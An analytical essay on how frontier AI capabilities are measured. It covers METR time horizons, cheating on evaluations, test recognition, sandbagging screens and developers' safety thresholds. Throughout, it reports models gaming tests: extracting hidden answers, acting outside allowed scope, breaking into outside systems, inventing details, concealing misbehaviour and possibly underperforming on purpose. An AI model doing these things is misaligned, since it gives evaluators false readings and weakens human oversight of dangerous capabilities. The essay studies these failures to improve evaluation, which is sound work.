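A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human would need for a task, not, as people often assume, how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

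### Saturation and the wide intervals of 2026

A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Saturation can affect the time horizon because METR needs some tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, many different curves fit the results about equally well.

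That happened in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, which is about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives two other reasons for the uncertainty. METR had few very long tasks, and more of those had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. Cotra, who works at METR, still took the result as evidence that her January forecasts had been too cautious. She had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that in February.

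In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) draws the more limited conclusion that the new model was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could say by how much, so the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical accident. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR had tried to stay ahead of this problem. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for the original estimates had taken contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to make new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR found that these generally fell within the earlier intervals. But when it added Mythos Preview on 8 May, just over three months after introducing the larger set, it warned that measurements above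 16 hours were unreliable.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks were too easy only at the 50% success level, and that even Mythos Preview would have plenty of room to improve if METR required 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, which METR also reports and which falls well within the range of its tasks. He also argues that 50% is a low bar because unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. That is a good objection to using the 50% figure to predict whether AI will replace programmers, but it has less force for misuse, because an attacker who can check the result may be satisfied with a model that works half the time.

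Estimates can also depend on very few tasks when no model is close to the ceiling. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time of publication. One more success would have raised the score in that range by about seven percentage points. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which developers already train their models on. When a developer adds more training data of this kind, the time horizon can rise without a matching improvement in other work. The critique doesn't claim that developers are targeting METR's tasks.

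### Witkin's criticism and METR's own caveats

The measure's harshest critic, Nathan Witkin, argues in *Against the METR graph* that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or become dangerous. He objects that the original tests' tasks are unrealistic, some of their solutions are public, and the human times are unreliable.

Witkin can cite METR's own paper to argue that its tasks are unrealistic. They involve no other agents, seldom punish a single mistake, rarely limit resources and are set in environments that change only when the model acts. METR scored the longer tasks for how "messy" they were, meaning how closely they resembled difficult real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It would have been a useful warning, but those models date from early 2025 or before. If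 the messier tasks also took longer, the figure alone doesn't show whether models struggled because of messiness or length.

Witkin's second concern is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's answers in training. Of METR's 170 original tasks, 97 came from the HCAST collection, and around 34% of that collection has public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of these 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions. Models may therefore have memorised some answers, which would make their measured horizons too long. If newer models had memorised more, progress would also look too fast.

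Witkin considers the human times the most serious problem. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks. Paying them $50 to $100 an hour could have lengthened the times by rewarding slow work, but Witkin reports that METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Someone on $75 an hour, working on a task that takes four hours on average, would earn $75 for an extra hour but could lose a $300 bonus for being the fastest. The delay would raise their expected pay only if it lowered their chance of being the fastest by less than 25 percentage points.

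Errors in the human times also affect the level of the horizons much more than the trend. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, METR's estimate of every model's horizon is twice what it should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

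METR may underestimate how long hard tasks take people, because it averages only successful attempts and leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time. Including the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which makes the models look better. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the measured trend could be wrong too.

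A deeper problem is that the time a task takes humans may not be the right measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without the usual assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

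In Lee's list, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise was in a range where extra minutes added little difficulty, so it probably overstates the improvement. The later rise to 12 hours was in a range where the scale works better, so this particular objection doesn't weaken it.

METR makes some of the critics' points itself. Its contractors know little about a task beforehand, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone familiar with the project might need much less time. Models also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It is especially cautious about horizons of months or years, because people usually collaborate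 on tasks that long, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

The measure ranks models on one broad kind of work, and the growth on those tasks holds even if the human completion times contain large errors, so Witkin goes too far when he says that it shows almost nothing. But the hours it assigns to each model are much less certain than the trend, so a government can't rely on the graph for the date when a model will be able to do a month's work unaided.

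### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published measurements that address two of these problems, the shortage of long tasks and of tasks requiring judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. They conclude that these capabilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

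*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. The new tasks reduce one kind of uncertainty by letting METR measure beyond the old ceiling of 16 hours, but they increase another because most of their human times are estimates. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on every task would be expensive, and some experts would not finish.

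Models did poorly on the judgement tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

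The models had still improved at evaluation design. METR had rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That rating evidently did not mean METR would use the design. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. There are only a few such tasks, people have to score them, and it may take months to show that a research idea is good.

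Designing evaluations is a small part of AI research, and models that fail at it could still speed up the rest. People at a laboratory could choose the experiments while models write the code, run the training and analyse the data. The speedup would depend on how much time people currently spend on each part.

### Tasks from inside the companies

Developers can check external validity by measuring how often models succeed at work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on its research teams' tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

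Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with what METR's measure would predict. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. When he uses a general capability index to extrapolate METR's results to the same models, the predicted horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

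Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. A researcher who knows the code may do in one hour what would take METR's contractor several hours, and Naam estimates the difference at up to ten times. At the full factor of ten, the gaps would shrink to about fourfold and threefold. They would still matter, but a threefold gap could come from vague instructions, poor tools or extrapolation errors, as well as from a real weakness in the models.

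Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because real horizons at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Whether that holds may depend on the success rate. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon barely changed, going from 13 minutes to 16. This is a very rough calculation, especially at 80%, where it extends the curves far below two hours. But if it is approximately right, models' ability to take on longer work improved much faster than their reliability. That helps a laboratory that can discard bad results much more than one that wants to hand over its research entirely.

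### Errors in both directions

A test can overstate a model's capabilities in one respect and understate them in another, as METR's time horizon does.

| Source of error | Effect on the time horizon | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| METR's contractors know less about a task than a company's own staff would | Too long, as a measure of staff work | None, if the factor is the same at every length |
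| METR leaves out failed human attempts | Too short; including them adds 28–47% | Less than 10% |
| Developers train on similar tasks | Too long | Too fast, if such training increases |
| Real work is messier than the tasks | Too long | Unknown |
| The scaffold or token budget is too weak | Too short | Too slow, because newer models gain more from a larger budget |

A test score can overstate a model's real ability because tests are artificial, or understate it because evaluators never try everything. Neither reason is enough to conclude that real ability must be below or above the score, and nobody can simply add up the effects, because some have no reliable estimate.

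Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, trace both kinds of error to the same requirements. A large automated test needs precisely specified tasks, and that precision lets developers train models on them. The test also has to be cheap enough to run hundreds of times, so a model may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or reaches a website's usage limit. A person could remove such an obstacle in a minute, but not for hundreds of runs.

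Kapoor and colleagues propose adding "open-world evaluations", in which evaluators give a model one long task, or a few, usually in a real setting with live services. The evaluators step in when the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, and afterwards they read the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score. No single feature is essential, so an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude models wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) counts even though it took place in a sandbox.

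For their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass its review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were. It also invented a phone number for the review, which an automatic test that only checked whether the app was published would have missed. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing their results, because agents might soon be able to flood the store with spam.

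This approach works well for showing that something is possible. The app is really in the store, so there is little doubt that the result holds outside a test. Allowing some human help also makes sense when the concern is misuse, since a criminal using the model could solve a CAPTCHA too. If the concern is a model acting alone, each intervention weakens the evidence, and evaluators need to record exactly what help the model received.

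It is much weaker evidence of what a model can't do. One success in one attempt is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%, and one failure with a rate as high as 95%. Thirty attempts would narrow this range a great deal, but would cost $600,000 at the C compiler's cost of about $20,000 a run. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests also can't cleanly rank models, because results may differ more between two runs of one model than between two models. Evaluators also can't fairly compare results from tests run a year apart, since the internet will have changed and may by then contain the answer.

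The most dangerous abilities are the hardest to test in this way. Nobody should ask a model to help make a real pathogen, so biologists have to work with harmless substitutes, which again raises doubts about external validity. In cybersecurity, evaluators need the owner's consent, as Anthropic had when its models searched Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws. The method suits AI research best, because developers already give models real projects and can watch what happens. Somebody still has to read the record, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Evaluators would probably use other models to do much of the reading, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that automated analysis may miss something important.

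## When the model cheats or recognises the test

The model's behaviour can also make a test result misleading. Cheating means getting a passing score by a method the task forbids, such as copying a hidden answer. Evaluation awareness means the model recognises that it is being tested. Sandbagging means the model deliberately underperforms.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more able than it is, which may lead a developer to add safeguards it doesn't need. Sandbagging, which makes a model look less able, is worse because the developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's capability score, but a model that does so can look for the answers or hold back. Test recognition matters most when evaluators measure propensity, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

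### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

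METR normally counts such runs as failures. This time it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Each treatment is in effect a guess about what the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. The figure of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

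The way cheating is scored on a handful of tasks can change the whole estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose the model attempts an eight-hour task six times, succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those runs are left out and 83% if they count as successes. The task is therefore too hard for the model by the first method and within its 50% horizon by the other two.

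Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, may be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating runs it missed as honest successes.

The treatment of cheating also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If horizons double every four months, the gap is about 18 months of progress.

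METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. The long-term trend is also poor evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it.

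### Cheating rates across five models

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines cheating on capture-the-flag puzzles, whose rules allow a model to hack only within a defined scope. AISI counted any action outside that scope, or against an explicit rule, as an attempt to cheat. All the models tried to cheat, though AISI did not prompt them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model made 475 runs.

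| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be likely by chance, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. It thinks the details of a model's training, including alignment training, have a large effect.

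AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor it used to read the records, another language model, may have missed some attempts. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. If the monitor caught four attempts in five, for example, the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 16% instead of 12.6%.

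Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often contained nothing about the forbidden action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

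These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the models' scores. AISI's staff read the records behind its published capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating remains in those results. This checking takes time, and AISI worries that evaluators under pressure to report quickly may not be able to do enough of it.

Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR reports finding five cheating runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 by Claude Opus 4.6 while measuring their time horizons, but it had used different infrastructure for the two models and had not checked them in the same way. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions influence how often a model cheats, so a model that cheats often on one set of tasks might cheat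 much less on another.

### Whether cheating is evidence of ability

A model that cheats successfully has shown that it can do whatever the cheating required, but the relevance of that depends on what the test was meant to measure. If a model finds the answers to a virology exam online, it has shown that it can search the web, and evaluators have learned very little about its knowledge of virology. If a model in a hacking test breaks into the software that scores it, it has shown some hacking ability, though perhaps against an easier target than the intended one. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to help themselves cheat, the break-in was better evidence of a dangerous ability than an honest pass on most puzzles would have been.

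Claude Opus 4.6's performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research, is a less clear case. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, guessed which test they came from, then found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the model got around the test by using the ability the test was supposed to measure. That is partly true, because finding the key took some research. But a single key can answer many questions, so the score doesn't show how the model would do on a question that has no published answer.

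Evaluators should also ask whether the same shortcut would exist outside the test. A model might exploit a weakness that the designers of a simulated company network overlooked. If real networks have similar weaknesses, it makes sense to count this as a success in an assessment of misuse, because an attacker doesn't care whether a model follows the rules. But hidden scoring code exists only in tests, so reading it wouldn't help a model carry out an attack.

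A failed attempt is weaker evidence of skill. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems through an outside service and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, although AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The episode shows more about the model's persistence than about its skill.

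Rule-breaking is also a poor way to compare what models can do. In August 2026, AISI reported on 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes its finding that in ten of these runs a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This is strong evidence about what those two models were inclined to do, but it doesn't show that the other five were unable to do the same.

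When evaluators find cheating, they can close the loophole and run the task again. The new runs measure the intended ability unless the model finds another loophole, and the old runs remain useful as evidence of what the model did. Rerunning is easy for a short puzzle but expensive for a task that takes days.

### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports such remarks in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 wrote about possibly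 being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did, although one of its measures showed the opposite.

OpenAI also measures a related behaviour it calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. When the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. Forkast notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's system card reports more metagaming than GPT-5.5's. A model that only reasons about how it will be graded may still do the task properly, so the rate of oversight gaming is more useful for judging a score.

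Developers use different scenarios and definitions, so the percentages can't be used to rank their models. The percentages also leave out any recognition that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic has looked for signs of this unwritten recognition in models' internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified (a software test), 16% of a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations.

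Counting how often a model says it is being tested can therefore mislead evaluators about how well it recognises tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that, in AISI's evaluation, Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising a test when asked.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on some difficult hacking problems, after placing a second, forbidden answer in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the forbidden answer most of the time, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was probably easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra reasoned about its grading in half of the cases. Astra also behaved well in the other half, which counts somewhat against the objection, but it may have recognised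 the test there without writing that down. OpenAI has since added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

A better way to find out is to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Opus 4.6. They recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts in which only one prompt described a test, and took the difference as a representation of that awareness. They then weakened this representation while the model worked. As a control, they did the same with representations of irrelevant differences, such as whether a train was arriving or leaving.

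Anthropic tried four such representations. Weakening one made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with harmful requests in simulated conversations, while weakening the others had much smaller effects. In three tests of more serious misconduct, including blackmail, the rate of bad behaviour stayed near zero. The ordinary results may therefore make Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer against misuse than it is. Another explanation, according to Anthropic, is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, both in tests and in real use.

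The results for ability were more reassuring. Anthropic repeated the experiment with two sets of questions on practical biology, and the scores did not change significantly. If the model had been holding back because it recognised a test, weakening that recognition should have raised its scores. But the questions were not among the company's dangerous-capability tests, and the intervention only partly worked. In the blackmail test, it removed nearly all the model's written remarks about being tested, but the model still recognised the test fairly often without mentioning it in writing.

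### How Anthropic screened Opus 4.6 for sandbagging

Anthropic also searched Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the final version of the model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors and low helpfulness, and for any sign that the model had considered any of these. A researcher then reviewed every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a raised score for other concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

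By the rule of three, 1,000 clean transcripts would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, provided the transcripts are independent and the screening catches every case. If the screening catches only half, the bound doubles to about 0.6%. If sandbagging leaves no visible sign, the screening catches nothing, and no number of clean transcripts would be evidence against it. The sample also mixed several versions of the model, so the bound wouldn't apply to the final version alone.

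For its second check, Anthropic looked for scores that fell during training, which could happen if a model learned to hold back. It compared successive versions of Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks and flagged eight where even a fairly low score for an earlier version was higher than a fairly high score for a later one.

| Flagged tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Scores were already near the top, and models could cheat on the tasks |
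| Three on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Later versions refused more often, but the helpful-only version scored highly |
| One on cybersecurity | A quirk of the model's behaviour in shorter contexts |
| Two more on such weapons | Not fully understood, but probably harmless variation |

The explanation for the three weapons tasks with high refusal rates is the most convincing, because it can be checked directly against the helpful-only version. The last two tasks are the most worrying, because they concern the subject in which a model would have most reason to hide its ability, and Anthropic had investigated them only cursorily. But two unexplained declines among about 200 tasks are weak evidence of sandbagging, since some scores will fall by chance or as a side effect of other training.

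This check would also miss a model that held back while its scores kept rising. If training raised the model's real success rate from 50% to 80%, but the model held its score to 55%, Anthropic would see a small improvement. The company acknowledges that subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words "could easily go undetected by an assessment like this".

### Why developers think sandbagging is unlikely

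Anthropic's main argument is that a current model would be unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing about its intention. A model that reasons in text would have to decide which tests to fail and how badly, across many transcripts, without once revealing the plan. For Opus 4.6, the clean transcripts and the unchanged biology scores both support this argument, though neither is strong evidence alone.

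OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being noticed when told to do so. This shows that Astra is capable of sandbagging, but not that it tends to do it. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI saw no sign that it was hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. However, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there, which weakens any argument that a sandbagging model would reveal what it was doing.

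Frequent cheating is some evidence against sandbagging too. A model that breaks the rules to pass a test is evidently trying to pass it, as one would expect if developers reward success in training. But a model could cheat on programming tasks and still hold back on weapons tasks, so the evidence applies mainly to the kind of test it cheated on.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, so METR thought the monitoring would probably catch more serious problems too. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means evaluators cannot tell from a low rate of misbehaviour alone whether a model has improved or is better at hiding. METR says that a traditional test before release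 cannot settle this and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Doubts about these assurances

In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was less sure of the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR expected models to recognise many of the assessment's scenarios as artificial, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It recommended that Anthropic investigate how often models recognise tests and how this affects their behaviour. METR's confidence rested partly on public use of Opus 4.6, which had by then gone on for weeks without a major incident.

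Other critics doubt that models will keep revealing their intentions in writing. Mowshowitz thinks this may stop just when a model becomes dangerous enough for it to matter. Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has warned that developers could make monitoring written reasoning useless if they build models that do much more of their thinking internally. Anthropic's argument depends on intentions sometimes appearing in text, so it would be much weaker for such a model.

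Mowshowitz suggests comparing dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. Suppose earlier models that scored 80% on ordinary molecular biology scored about 60% on questions relevant to weapons. If a new model also scores 80% on the first but only 25% on the second, the evaluators should find out why. The model might be sandbagging or refusing to answer, or the developer might have removed dangerous material from its training data. To investigate, the evaluators can try fine-tuning, which often recovered abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden in small models.

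### Restricting the claims a report may make

Since nobody can yet rule out that a model behaves differently in tests, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose limiting what developers conclude from them. They define the evaluation differential as

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

where *P* is the rate of some behaviour, measured on the same tasks in a setting that resembles a test and in one that resembles ordinary use. An average over both settings can't reveal the difference. A model that does something every time in tests and never in use has the same average, 50%, as a model that does it half the time in both.

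How much a differential between test and use weakens a claim depends on what is being claimed. A claim that the model did something under test conditions remains true whatever the differential is. A claim about how often the model will do it in use becomes less certain. Claims that the rate in use is below some limit are the most vulnerable. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the rate in use is 25%, so the claim is false although the test appeared to support it.

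The same calculation works for rule-out claims. If a developer would add safeguards at a 50% success rate and the model scores 20%, sandbagging changes the decision only if it lowered the score by at least 30 percentage points. At a score of 45%, five points would be enough.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose an audit, called TRACE, to measure the differential. The auditor writes down the exact claim, repeats the tasks in a setting that resembles real use, and removes possible signs of a test one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. The auditor then reports the original claim alongside the narrower one the evidence supports. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply TRACE to a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly. Covert actions became rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation, and when the researchers suppressed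 that awareness, covert actions increased again. The narrower claim is that training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions.

So far, Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the method only to published reports, so nobody knows how large the differential is for most tests. The result will also depend on who decides what counts as ordinary use. If developers decide alone, they could choose a setting that favours their claims, so the researchers want independent auditors to be able to challenge the choice. Some tasks have no realistic counterpart, and the researchers would treat any claim based on them as undetermined. Many tests of weapons knowledge may belong in that group, because evaluators can't easily build a version that looks like an ordinary request.

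## How developers turn results into safety conclusions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to give it, even when the test results are uncertain. They defend these decisions in their system cards, mostly with four kinds of argument.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model scored too low to be dangerous | The test would have revealed the ability, and the limit is in the right place |
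| Comparison | The model is no more dangerous than one the developer has already accepted | The earlier judgement was right, and the new model really is no stronger |
| Precaution | The model may be dangerous, so it gets stronger safeguards | The safeguards work |
| Containment | The model is dangerous, but safeguards prevent serious harm | The safeguards work, even against determined attackers |

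A single card often contains more than one of these arguments, because developers assess each kind of danger separately.

### Scores below a threshold

A developer making a threshold argument states what score would be worrying and shows that the model scored lower. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew conclusions from their results. He found that they seldom explained what score would have worried them, even when their models did very well.

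After testing o3 in biology, OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four tests, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was becoming saturated. AI Lab Watch objected that such results suggest the danger is already present, and that OpenAI gave no reason for thinking otherwise. In cybersecurity, OpenAI based its safety conclusion on its models not doing well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been enough.

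Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet reliably get people past the main bottlenecks to making a weapon. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. When it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models scored below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning its earlier statement.

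None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that Gemini was not, but he objected that readers had to take most of the conclusions on trust.

OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra addresses much of this criticism for biology. For the High threshold, which concerns help for novices with known threats, OpenAI gives a limit for each test and explains where it came from. For three tests, the limit is the score of an expert who did better than about 80% of the others. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score of the experts' most common answers. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

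| Test | Limit | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result for tacit knowledge depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or deliberately didn't fully answer, another 16. Without those 16, it scored 86%, which is above the limit. Since three of the four results were above their limits, OpenAI treated Astra as High, but said laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion.

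OpenAI uses test thresholds to argue that Astra is below the Critical level in biology. A model reaches that level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the engineering without a human. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, 0.40 against 0.60 on predicting how mutations change a protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter. The fourth test measured errors in forecasting how a virus would evolve, where lower is better, and Astra scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40.

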